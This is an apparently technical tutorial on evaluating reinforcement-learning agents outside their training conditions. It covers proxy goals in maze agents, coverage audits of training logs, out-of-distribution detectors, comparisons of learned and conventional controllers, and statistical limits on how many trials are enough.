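No list of features is complete, because nobody can think of everything that stays constant throughout training. High reward in training doesn't show that the agent learned the right goal either. If 1% of training scenarios separate the pad from the mast, a drone that always seeks the mast loses at most 1% of the available reward, and training may never correct it. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, agents trained on randomly generated mazes kept pursuing the proxy until it differed from the intended goal in about 10% of the mazes in two of the tasks, and about 1% in the third. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in only 2% of training levels greatly helped agents learn to pursue it.

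Training methods can also find the distinguishing scenarios automatically. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that favour scenarios where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible score, is high. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more practice on those mazes. Even when only 1% of the original mazes had the cheese away from the corner, all of these methods taught the mouse to find it. They were less reliable when the software had to estimate the best possible score, and in a task with keys and chests one of them did worse than ordinary random training. They also need some way of producing distinguishing scenarios. If there isn't one, the agent may have to ask a person what to do when it meets something unfamiliar.

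### Does a small network have goals at all?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still object to the word "goal". The maze agent is a network that turns pixels into moves, and saying that it "wants" crosses may add nothing to saying that it moves towards them.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness only reflects how well a chosen model fits a system, and is not an objective, measurable property. They imagine a mouse in a maze with a black hole that swallows it whichever way it goes. Every move is then optimal for reaching the hole, so under some formal definitions the mouse might count as pursuing it. They also ask how precisely anyone can state a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger.

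The best reply accepts much of this. Shah and colleagues' definition depends only on whether the agent's behaviour amounts to doing some task well, so the agent need not represent a goal internally or desire anything. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) likewise measures how accurately a system's actions can be predicted by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal. On this view, ascribing a goal is worthwhile if it predicts something that a record of past behaviour does not. Brown and Young's scores meet this standard. The 24 scores fitted to an agent's choices in 207 pairings usually predicted its choices in the other 69 correctly, whereas a list of the 207 choices contains no prediction about the rest.

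The claim that an agent is pursuing a goal has some content because it can turn out to be false. Langosco and colleagues tested whether movement on a 20 × 20 grid was better explained by an agent pursuing some location or following a fixed rule with no aim. The probability that it was pursuing a location was 0.9999 for a path that led reliably to the wrong place and 0.07 for one that mostly wandered at random. However, they had scripted these paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

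Rajcic and Søgaard's point about precision is harder to answer. "Seeks yellow" and "seeks whatever is bright in the green grid" predicted the same behaviour until someone put a green line in the maze. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how well anyone can predict what an agent will do in a new environment from its past behaviour alone, even if a model of the world guides everything it does. An evaluator needs to distinguish only between descriptions of the drone's goal that would send it to different places at the sites where it will fly.

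## How can an evaluator tell whether a condition was new to the agent?

A drone that completes a left-hand track has gone beyond its training only if it had not already practised left-hand turns. Someone watching the flight cannot tell whether it had. Even the engineers who drew the training tracks may not know, because a drone strays off the tracks while it learns and may have turned left then.

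"Unseen" can mean that either the evaluator or the agent has not seen a condition. In Weltevrede and colleagues' coloured cross, an evaluator who watched only the finished policy would count 24 of the 32 colour-and-square combinations as new, although the agent may have visited many of them in training.

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and call a condition familiar because it looks familiar. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) describes mazes in which the agent sees only the squares next to it and can always reach the goal by following blue tiles. One training maze also has a shortcut. A new maze gives the agent the same first view as that one but needs a different route, so an agent that has memorised the shortcut goes the wrong way. The mazes are only an illustration, but the paper also reports evidence that networks encode which level they are in. In the Procgen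 games, a simple classifier given only a network's internal features picked the right training level out of 200 in 49% of cases, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, even complete statistics on the observations would not help an evaluator tell that a condition was new. An agent starts on the left 70% of the time, and its camera shows "left" 70% of the time. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera is now mirrored, so it still shows "left" 70% of the time. The observations look normal until the agent moves and the picture shifts the wrong way.

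### Which part of the problem changed

The mirrored camera changes both the starting states and how the agent observes them, which are two of the five components in Wibowo and colleagues' taxonomy. To compare all five, the team built a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles and one goal, and trained agents there with three standard algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO. After 250 episodes they changed one component and continued training for another 150. The table gives the average success rate over those 150 episodes. In the 50 episodes before the change, DQN succeeded 96% of the time, A2C 81% and PPO 73%.

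| Component | Before the change | After the change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent starts at the bottom | Agent starts on the right | 55% | 72% | 59% |
| Dynamics | Obstacles stand still | Obstacles move one square per step | 80% | 59% | 46% |
| Observation | View centred on the agent | View shifted by one square in both directions | 44% | 56% | 76% |
| Reward | −10 for an obstacle, +10 for the goal | −1 and +1, with a larger cost per move | 75% | 63% | 68% |
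| Execution of the policy | Network outputs used as they are | Outputs rounded to fixed steps | 87% | 82% | 81% |

Moving obstacles did the most harm to PPO, while DQN recovered from them better than PPO or A2C did. The shifted view was the worst change for DQN and A2C, but PPO soon recovered to nearly the level it would have reached without the shift. Some of PPO's figures are above 73% because it was still improving when the change came. The smaller differences mean little, since each condition had only five runs and the results varied widely between them.

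Because the agents kept training, these results measure relearning as well as robustness. The team also reports the immediate effect of each change, but it calculated success as a moving average over 50 episodes. The first episode after a change could shift that average by at most two percentage points, so the experiment shows little about how well the agents coped before relearning.

The taxonomy is most useful to an evaluator as a checklist. The evaluator can compare the simulator's settings with the test site to find changes such as a new starting position, a heavier load or a different camera mount, and can compare software versions to find out whether the deployed network uses rounded numbers. Wibowo and colleagues acknowledge that identifying an unknown change from the agent's data is still an open problem.

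### A coverage audit

The evaluator needs a coverage audit, which compares the test with a record of training, because a list of settings does not show which situations the agent encountered.

1. Log the observation and the action at every step of training, from the first episode to the last, or a random sample if the full log is too large. Note the episode each entry came from.
2. Choose a way to measure the distance between two entries, using either the observations themselves or the features that the network computes from them.
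3. Set aside some complete training episodes. For each of their states, find the distance to the nearest state in the rest of the log, and take as the threshold the distance that 95% of them fall within.
4. Find the nearest logged neighbours of every state in the test. Averaging over five or ten neighbours prevents one freak entry from counting as coverage.
5. Report the share of test states beyond the threshold and where in the test they occurred.

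Suppose a drone observes its speed and how far the next gate is to its left or right. The evaluator counts a difference of one metre sideways, or 2 m/s in speed, as one unit of distance, and gets a threshold of 0.6. To keep the arithmetic short, the table uses only the nearest neighbour.

| Test state | Nearest state in the training log | Distance | Beyond 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 3 m right, 10 m/s | 2.8 m right, 10.4 m/s | √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28 | No |
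| Gate 1 m left, 6 m/s | 0.7 m left, 6.8 m/s | √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 | No |
| Gate 5 m right, 14 m/s | 5 m right, 12 m/s | 1.0 | Yes |
| Gate 5 m left, 10 m/s | 2 m left, 10 m/s | 3.0 | Yes |

If 72 of the 400 states in the whole flight are beyond the threshold, the share outside is 18%. The evaluator set the threshold so that about 5% of states, or 20 here, would be outside even on a training track. If 60 of the 72 come from two left turns, those turns are the new part of the test, and the evaluator has two new events to study rather than 60.

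The result depends heavily on the choice of distance. If one unit stood for 10 m/s instead of 2, the fast approach to the right-hand gate would be at most 0.2 from its neighbour and might well count as familiar. A distance can also leave out something important. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) measures how far a robot's gripper is from the paths in its training demonstrations, but uses only the gripper's position, so a gripper on a training path but turned the wrong way would have a distance of zero.

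The network's features can give a more relevant distance because they leave out some detail that the policy doesn't use. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) argues that unusual features are a better sign of coming failure than unusual raw observations. But if a network has learned to ignore something that now matters, such as a dial that never moved in training, its features won't change when the dial moves. Running the audit on both the features and the raw observations is safer.

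*FreeSpeed* (2026) measures how far an input is from the training data by averaging its distance to the five nearest training examples in the robot policy's feature space. For comparison, it calculates the same average for each training example after removing that example from the set. The moments just before and after the example stay in the set and are nearly identical to it, so the distance treated as normal is probably too small. Holding out complete episodes avoids this problem.

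The log should include actions because an agent can do something new in a familiar state. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) found that, at one of its thresholds, thinly covered states accounted for 0.2% of the activity in a large log of purchase orders, but thinly covered pairs of state and action accounted for 3.2%. Checking each variable's range separately would also miss new combinations of familiar values, such as 14 m/s with a gate 5 m to the right. Some measures in the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) count pairs of values for this reason.

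Even a good audit of the training logs shows only that the agent has been near a state, not that it learned what to do there. Green and colleagues trained a drone policy on four courses in succession. The logs held thousands of entries from the first course, but the policy could no longer fly it. An evaluator should therefore check when the nearest logged states were recorded and how well the agent did in those episodes.

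*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) tested policies trained by imitation on a real robot arm, using ten placements of a ball, and compared success with each placement's distance from the nearest training example. Policies trained on 12 demonstrations tended to succeed less often at more distant placements (a correlation of −0.53). With 200 demonstrations, every placement had an example within about 11 mm, and the relationship disappeared. Ten placements are too few for a firm conclusion, and at one of the hardest, the ball was also partly out of the camera's view. Even with 200 demonstrations, that placement was just outside the area the training examples spanned, but it was only 6 mm from one of them. Whether it counts as "outside training" depends on whether the evaluator uses the area spanned or the distance to the nearest example.

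An audit is impossible without the training records. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning* ran into this with a published robot model whose training data are undocumented.

### Automatic detectors

An *out-of-distribution detector* is a program that learns from normal episodes and then scores how unusual each new step is. Evaluators can run one on test recordings, and engineers can run one during deployment. Detectors for control policies take three main approaches.

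*Ensemble disagreement* trains several networks to predict what happens next, each on a different sample of the same data. The networks usually agree where they had plenty of data and differ where they had little, so the spread of their predictions serves as the novelty score. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), which applies the idea to estimates of future reward, cautions that disagreement alone does not distinguish random noise from a real change in conditions.

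Density and reconstruction methods estimate how typical a state is of the training data. A density estimate is low where few training states were nearby. An autoencoder, a network that compresses each state and then rebuilds it, usually rebuilds unfamiliar states less accurately.

A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and the score is the prediction error. If the agent commands a right turn and the drone drifts left, the error is large even though drifting left is not unusual in itself.

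*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, including a lunar lander and a walking humanoid. The researchers trained ten policies for each task and fitted the detectors to 30 normal episodes per policy. A fault began a third of the way through each test episode: noisy sensors, sensor readings that dropped to zero, a sudden jump in all readings, or a stuck actuator. The ranking score in the table, AUROC, is the probability that a detector scores a step with the fault higher than a normal one, and guessing would give 0.5.

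| Detector | Ranking score | Normal steps flagged when 95% of faulty steps are caught | Average steps to first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density estimate | 0.715 | 61% | 47 |
| Autoencoder | 0.861 | 33% | 31 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 35% | 27 |
| Dynamics model, single network | 0.911 | 24% | 12 |
| Dynamics model, several networks (PEDM) | 0.917 | 22% | 13 |
| ACTI, the team's own detector | 0.958 | 13% | 11 |

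Even the best of these would flag about 130 of the 1,000 steps in a normal humanoid episode if it had to catch 95% of faulty steps. The alarm times come from a stricter threshold, which flagged about 5% of normal steps. These times are less impressive than they look, because an alarm that went off at random on 5% of steps would also sound after about 20 steps on average.

ACTI uses one model to predict the next state and another to infer the previous one, and looks for unusual differences between how well the two fit. A version with only the forward model ranked steps about as well and raised the alarm slightly sooner, and the team recommends it. Averaging scores over 20 steps helped much more than including the backward model, and so did comparing each score with what is normal at that point in an episode, though that gain was smaller.

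That second adjustment deals with a problem that has distorted many evaluations of detectors. Prediction errors often rise towards the end of an episode, for example when a lander touches down, and faults in these tests always begin partway through. A detector can therefore appear to find the fault when its score has only risen with time. When Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of fault-free episodes as faulty, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect a fault. The table avoids this by comparing each faulty step with a normal step at the same point in a matching episode.

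The table also leaves out some of the hardest faults, because the team averaged over only the four faults it could control properly in all six tasks. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), an earlier study with one lunar-lander policy, includes a fault in which observations arrive up to ten steps late. Each late observation is one the lander normally receives, so a detector that examines states one at a time finds nothing unusual. PEDM did best of the eight detectors on this fault, with a ranking score of 0.697, but it would have had to flag 85% of normal steps to catch 95% of late ones.

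PEDM also had the best average ranking score in that study, yet it took an average of 272 steps, out of a possible 334, to raise an alarm. The team had set the threshold at the highest score from normal data, and most faulty steps scored below it. To choose a detector, an evaluator therefore needs the false-alarm rate and the delay at the threshold that will be used, as well as the ranking score.

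### Harmless changes and harmful ones

All these figures measure how well detectors find a change, but a change doesn't necessarily harm the agent. For three of the four faults in the table, the team altered the recordings after the episode finished, so nobody knows how the policy would have performed.

Results from robot arms show that detecting novelty is different from predicting failure. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EqC*, tested a policy trained by imitation on a set of simulated tasks and on altered versions, with changes such as a different camera angle, lighting or layout. It succeeded in 94.3% of runs on the original tasks and 65.8% on the altered ones. A detector that flagged every altered scene and no original one would detect novelty perfectly, but about two thirds of its alarms would be for runs that succeeded, and it would miss every failure on the original tasks.

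EqC tries to detect failure directly. The policy produces each action by starting from random noise and refining it in steps, and EqC measures how far that refinement departs from the pattern learned in training. It detected 77.9% of failed runs and wrongly flagged 8.5% of successful ones, while an earlier method detected 61.3% and wrongly flagged 10.2%.

A large change can be harmless if the policy does not use what changed. For example, a new floor colour may greatly increase an autoencoder's error but have no effect on a robot that walks using only its joint sensors. Changes of the same nominal size can also do very different amounts of harm. In published results that Wibowo and colleagues examined, random noise in a simulated running robot's observations cut its return by 84%, while noise with the same standard deviation in its actions cut it by 34%.

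Some harmful changes do not appear in the data that a detector receives. None of the 15 detectors used rewards, so when Mittag and colleagues changed only the reward, the scores stayed exactly the same. Similarly, if a person wants the room at 18°C but has no dial to set the temperature, the task changes without any change in what the heating controller observes. Detectors can also miss the conditions that expose a wrong goal. If the lamps on a drone's gates are placed three metres to one side, each camera image may still show only familiar objects, such as a gate and a lamp.

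*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) avoids this problem by defining a harmful shift as one that makes performance worse than normal by more than a set amount. The evaluator then has to measure performance, which takes longer than scoring an observation and may require checking results by hand. Detectors trained to predict failure may learn to detect dim light instead if all the failures in their training data happened in dim light. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore recommends testing these detectors on kinds of change left out of their training.

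### Finding new manoeuvres in the logs

An audit of which states the training covered can detect new places but not new manoeuvres. To find new manoeuvres, the evaluator has to compare the agent's sequences of movement with those in the training log, because a manoeuvre that surprises a pilot may be routine for the agent.

Sometimes an evaluator can tell by searching the training log. In He and colleagues' study, a humanoid hopping along a row of stones landed twice in a row on its right foot. An evaluator could search the log for consecutive right-foot landings. Thousands of them would mean the hop was a practised skill, while none would mean it was new, at least as a complete movement.

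When evaluators don't know what to look for, they can cut the test and training logs into short windows, perhaps one second long, and find the closest training window to each test window. The windows should describe movement relative to the robot's body, not to a map, and the comparison should allow for differences in timing. For example, a foot might rise and fall through heights of 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 in one recording and 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 in another. Comparing the first five values of each in order gives a total difference of 4, although the second recording shows the same step at half speed. *Dynamic time warping* stretches and compresses the sequences to find the best alignment, which reduces the difference to 0. If speed makes the manoeuvre difficult, evaluators should record it separately, because the warping would hide differences in speed.

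The evaluator then groups the windows that have no close match, since forty of them might all show the same new kind of turn. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts known trajectories into clusters, each with a centre and a radius. It treats a new trajectory that falls outside every radius as a candidate for new behaviour, then clusters the candidates. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead builds a graph of which situations follow which, and splits it into groups that correspond to recognisable behaviours.

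The number of behaviours found this way depends on how different two movements must be to count as separate. *Learning from the Test* (2026) counted behavioural patterns among the weaknesses it found in several simulated agents. It found about 100 patterns for an agent that balances a pole on a cart when the distance threshold was 0.1, about 25 at 0.2 and fewer than four at 0.3. A count of new behaviours is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold.

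The length of the window also matters. If an agent follows a familiar climb with a familiar jump, every half-second window may have a match in training while no five-second window does. Comparing several lengths helps an evaluator distinguish a new combination of known movements from a new movement.

The evaluator should also run the same search on training episodes left out of the log. If 4% of the windows in those episodes have no match, then 5% in the test flights is little evidence of new conditions. If the test figure is 20%, the evaluator should watch the unmatched test windows.

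## How should performance beyond training be measured?

After a coverage audit, an evaluator knows which test conditions were new to the agent and can measure how well it performs in them. Before the first trial, the evaluator should decide what counts as a success, which scenarios to test, which controller to compare with, and how many times to train the agent. Deciding after seeing the results can easily lead to choices that make the agent look better.

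### Deciding before the test

A success criterion should cover how the robot moves as well as where it gets to. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a walking policy for the Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, including one without limits on torque, joint speed and similar quantities. That version still made reasonable progress over rough ground in simulation, reaching an average terrain level of 2.5, compared with 3.1 for their full method. But it broke an operating limit in 53% of control steps, which might wreck a real robot. A criterion based only on progress would have missed this. In hardware tests, the team counted any manual intervention as a failure, so nobody had to judge afterwards whether a rescued run would have succeeded anyway.

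The evaluator also has to set aside test scenarios that play no part in training or in choosing between policies. Suppose a team has 60 policies that each succeed half the time, and tries each one 20 times. On average, the highest score will be about 75%, purely by luck. Reporting that score would overstate the policy's success rate by about 25 percentage points.

*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses three sets of scenarios. The researchers trained agents in one setting of a simulator's physics, used 25 other settings to choose between policies, and tested the final policy in 100 more. The separate test settings matter because the method adjusts the reward by trial and error. In each of up to 100 rounds, it trains 60 policies with slightly different rewards and carries forward the one that scores best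 in the 25 settings. The 100 test settings give a fair score for the final policy, but they can't show why it did well. The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from picking the best of many policies, not from the adjusted rewards.

### Varying one condition, then two

The same team ran a parameter sweep on four simulated robots: a balancing pendulum, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged runner and a four-legged walker. They varied torso mass and floor friction, or torso mass and gravity for the pendulum. They set each property to 15 values, from 0.1 to 4.5 times normal, and recorded the average return for all 225 combinations.

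The 25 settings used to choose policies had multipliers of up to 3.0. When one property went above 3.0 and the other stayed within the range, the policies kept earning high returns in most tasks. When both went above 3.0, returns dropped sharply. (The policies had trained only at 1.0, so almost the whole grid was outside their training. The range up to 3.0 is where the team had selected them for doing well.)

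An evaluator who varied one property at a time would have tested about 30 settings, none with both properties above 3.0, and concluded that the agent was robust.

Mass and gravity may matter together because the pendulum's weight is their product. The pendulum weighs nine times as much as normal when both are set to 3.0, but only 4.5 times as much when mass is 4.5 and gravity is 1.0, so by weight this "extreme" setting is well inside the range. With both at 4.5, it weighs about 20 times as much as normal. Similarly, the grip available to a foot on the floor depends on both the friction coefficient and the weight pressing down. If a combined quantity like this explains the results, the evaluator should report performance against it as well as against each property.

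A low return in the far corner of the grid is also hard to interpret alone, because the settings there may be too hard for any policy. Training a specialist policy at a few of the extreme settings would show roughly how much of the drop was avoidable.

Testing every combination of values soon takes too many tests, since five properties with 15 values each make 759,375 combinations. A compromise is to vary each property separately, then vary together the pairs most likely to interact, and finally test random combinations of all five.

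### Baselines and training seeds

In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025) trained a policy directly on a one-tenth-scale model racing car for about 20 minutes. They did this three times with different random seeds, then ran each policy on a new track without further training. They planned to let each policy drive until it had completed 20 laps without leaving the track.

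| Controller on the new track | Best lap | Average lap | Times it left the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 8.55 s | 8.62 s | 0 |
| Learned policy, seed 1 | 7.99 s | 8.37 s | 1 |
| Learned policy, seed 2 | 7.59 s | 7.78 s | 14 |
| Learned policy, seed 3 | 8.21 s | 8.41 s | 7 |

Only the policy trained with seed 1 transferred. The other two were so unstable that the team ended their tests early. Lap times alone would make the learned policies look successful, because the times include only clean laps. The seed 2 policy was the fastest but left the track most often. Across all three seeds, the learned policies' clean laps averaged 8.10 s, about half a second less than the conventional controller's.

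Even the successful seed, seed 1, has to be judged against the conventional controller, because the learned policy only adds corrections to that controller's commands. These corrections change the steering by up to about 9° and the speed by between −0.5 and +2 m/s. If the policy had output only zeros, the car would still have driven round the new track without a mistake. Seed 1 therefore showed only that the policy's corrections could still save a quarter of a second per lap there, with one excursion, and not that a learned policy could drive on a new track by itself.

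One success in three seeds gives only a rough estimate of how often this training method produces a policy that transfers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 91%. Someone who plans to use seed 1's policy needs more trials of it, but someone who plans to train a new policy needs more seeds, because trials of a single policy all share whatever luck it had in training. Kordos and colleagues handled this correctly in simulation by training 12 seeds of each main version, averaging the results within each seed, and calculating confidence intervals from the 12 averages.

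The number of seeds also limits what a statistical test can detect. Usaratniwart and colleagues trained five policies with their method and five with ordinary training for each robot. On the hopper, their method's average test return was 1,674, against 622 for ordinary training. The p-value was 0.0079, but they reported no significant difference because they had divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by eight, to 0.00625, to account for making eight comparisons.

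No result could have passed with five seeds per group. Their test uses only the rank order of the ten scores, and there are 252 ways to divide ten ranks into two groups of five. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/252, or 0.0079, which occurs when every policy in one group beats every policy in the other. The hopper result reached this minimum. Six seeds per group would have lowered the minimum to about 0.002, so this calculation would have been worth doing before training.

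### When simulation favours the wrong policy

Kordos and colleagues also compared two versions of their walking policy that differed only in whether the reward included a penalty for using energy. The version without the penalty did better in simulation but worse on the real robot.

| Test | No energy penalty | Energy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average terrain level in simulation | 3.72 | 3.11 |
| Real robot, flat ground | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
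| Real robot, 10 cm and 20 cm obstacles, then a ramp down | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Real robot, ramp up, then a 10 cm platform | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The difference on the harder down-ramp course is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, a split as uneven as 0 and 4 would occur about 5% of the time. On the up-ramp course, a split as uneven as 3 and 5 would occur about 44% of the time, so that result by itself is only weak evidence that one version is better.

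The likely cause is the way each version moves. The robot trained without the energy penalty learned to bound and had no foot on the ground 22–26% of the time, while the one trained with the penalty trotted and always kept at least one foot down. A robot in mid-air can't correct a badly timed command, and real hardware adds delays that the simulator left out. Adding a 20-millisecond delay to the simulation raised the bounding robot's speed error from 0.17 to 0.47 m/s, but the trotting robot's only from 0.19 to 0.26 m/s.

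The simulator could therefore have predicted the hardware result if the original test had included the delay. Evaluators should add delays, sensor errors and weaker motors to simulated tests before using those tests to choose a policy. It also helps to try several of the best policies on the real robot, not just the top one.

The simulated measure, "terrain level," records how far a robot has advanced through a series of increasingly difficult training terrains. Another weakness of this measure is that the robot moves up a level when it travels more than half the length of a terrain patch, so a policy can reach a high level without crossing any patch reliably.

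### Combining success and speed in one score

For a racing drone, finishing slowly and crashing quickly are both poor results. Green and colleagues therefore compared their drone policies using a *performance-weighted success score*:

S = average over the test tracks of (success rate ÷ lap time in seconds).

Suppose a drone finishes 80% of its runs on one track with a lap time of 4 s, and 50% of its runs on another with a lap time of 5 s. Dividing each completion rate by the lap time gives 0.20 and 0.10, and the drone's score is their average, 0.15. A track it never finishes scores zero.

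Policies with similar success rates can have very different scores. The version of the generalist policy given exact gate positions had a success rate of 69.8% and a score of 0.165, while the version using a simulated camera had a success rate of 60.8% and a score of 0.052. Dividing each success rate by its score suggests typical lap times of roughly 4 s and 12 s, so the camera version seems to have flown far more slowly.

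Very different drones can have the same score. One that finishes every run with 6 s laps scores 0.167, and so does one that flies 3.6 s laps but crashes in 40% of its runs, which would rule it out for most purposes. Short tracks also count for more, because a perfect record adds 0.33 on a track with 3 s laps and only 0.17 on one with 6 s laps. And because the formal definition uses the fastest lap, a drone gains nothing from consistent lap times.

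The choice of measure also changes how large an improvement looks. The generalist's score was 7.4 times as high as the earlier method's, while its success rate was 29 times as high. The earlier method's two figures are inconsistent, since a score of 0.022 with a success rate of 2.4% would require laps of about one second. They probably come from different versions of the policy, because Green and colleagues limited the drone's thrust for the success-rate comparison.

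The published scores are also the highest that each agent reached on the test tracks during training. Picking the best of many results slightly inflates every agent's score. Green and colleagues note that scores are comparable only between agents tested on the same tracks. Reporting the success rate and lap time for each track alongside the score would avoid most of these problems.

### Certificates of generalisation

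Success rates don't show where a run started to go wrong. In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) propose checking every step instead. Their method applies to families of similar tasks in which an agent has to reach a goal and avoid unsafe states. In one family, a car drives past an obstacle to a goal, and the starting point and goal both move one unit left from each task to the next.

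A *certificate* is a function that assigns a number to every combination of state and task. The number works like a countdown to the goal, and it has to meet four conditions:

1. It is zero or more at every safe state in a set of demonstrations.
2. It falls by at least a fixed amount at every step of a demonstration until the car reaches the goal.
3. It is higher at the goal of one task than at the start of the next.
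4. It is negative at every unsafe state.

Suppose the number starts at 12 and falls by at least 0.5 per step. It can't go below zero on the way to the goal, so the car must arrive within 24 steps. The car also can't pass through an unsafe state, because the number would be negative there. Subramanian and colleagues prove that if such a function exists, every demonstration it covers succeeds. The proof doesn't need the third condition, which is meant to capture the pattern linking one task to the next.

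The team trains a neural network on demonstrations from the first four or five tasks in a family to meet the conditions as closely as possible. They then run each agent on later tasks and count the states that violate a condition. If the number rises instead of falling at three of the 30 steps in a run, the violation rate is 10%. Every step after a collision counts as a violation, so a car that hits the obstacle at step 6 has a rate of at least 80%.

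The team compared ten learning algorithms on a simulated car and two simulated robot arms, using 15 unseen tasks for the car and six for each arm, and repeated each experiment ten times. Algorithms with fewer violations solved more of the unseen tasks. The team charts this relationship but gives no correlation coefficient. Some of the relationship is automatic, because a collision makes the agent fail the task and adds a violation for every remaining step.

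The proof covers only the demonstrations. The certificate is a neural network, so on a new task it is also working outside its training, and its numbers may be wrong even if the agent drives perfectly. A sensible detour could also produce violations, because none of the demonstrations included that route.

The method also needs good demonstrations, which the team obtained from a planner that could produce both successful and failed runs. They acknowledge that such demonstrations may not be available for complex or poorly understood environments. The evaluator has to run the agent on the unseen tasks anyway and can easily count successes directly, so the certificate is most useful for finding the step at which an agent stopped making progress. The experiments don't test whether the certificate can rank agents using fewer runs.

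### How many trials are enough?

With the energy penalty, the Go2 succeeded in all five trials on the up-ramp course. If its true success rate were 55%, it would still succeed five times in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so the *one-sided 95% lower bound* on its success rate is only about 55%. On the down-ramp course, it succeeded in four of five trials, which gives a lower bound of about 34%.

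The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. If q is the failure rate, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

q ≈ 3/n

when n is more than about 20.

| Trials, all successful | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that most studies of robot arms use between 10 and 60 hardware trials. Even 60 successes in 60 trials can't rule out a failure rate of nearly one in 20.

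Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 100 hours at two minutes each. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. The robot also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 2,000 trials, half the permitted rate, would complete 3,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time.

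### Which conditions a bound covers

These calculations assume that each trial is an independent random draw from the conditions the evaluator cares about. Repeating a trial under the same conditions violates that assumption. Suppose a drone flies 25 runs on each of 40 randomly chosen tracks, as many runs as in Green and colleagues' test, and never crashes. For 1,000 clean runs, the rule gives a maximum failure rate of 0.3%. But if the drone always crashes on certain kinds of track, only the number of tracks matters, and after 40 clean tracks it could still crash on 7% of all tracks.

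The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose a delivery robot fails on 0.1% of dry trips and 5% of icy ones. If 1% of the test trips are icy, its overall failure rate is about 0.15%. In a town where 20% of trips are icy, the same robot would fail on about 1.1% of trips, roughly seven times the rate in the test. If the evaluator records the failure rate separately for each condition, anyone can recalculate the total for a new mix. This doesn't work if the new mix includes a condition that was absent from the test, such as deep snow, because the robot's failure rate in that condition is unknown.

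A 95% bound on performance beyond training is meaningful only if the evaluator has defined which scenarios count as "beyond training" and drawn the test scenarios from them at random. Hand-picked scenarios don't meet this requirement, however hard they are. People designed nine of the 40 tracks in the drone study, so even its overall success rate isn't an estimate for a clearly defined population of tracks.

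### Stopping a comparison early

Comparing two policies also takes many trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 80% and 90%, an evaluator needs about 200 trials of each policy. Checking the results along the way and stopping once the difference looks significant makes false positives more likely, because each check is another chance for a random difference to look significant. With five evenly spaced checks, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one about 14% of the time.

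A *sequential test* allows for repeated checking. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced one for trials that end in either success or failure, and *AnyRank* (2026) uses sequential tests to rank policies. Snyder and colleagues' version, N-SCORE, also accepts partial scores. It works like a series of bets that the new policy is better than the old one. The evaluator starts with 1 point and runs both policies once per round. If r(new) and r(old) are their scores between 0 and 1, the evaluator multiplies the points by

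1 + ξ × (r(new) − r(old)),

where ξ, the size of the bet, is between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier rounds. If the evaluator reaches 20 points, the test concludes that the new policy is better.

If the new policy is no better, the bets don't increase the evaluator's points on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 points is at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator checks the total. With ξ fixed at 0.5, a round in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the points by 1.5, so eight such rounds without a loss raise the total from 1 to 25.6.

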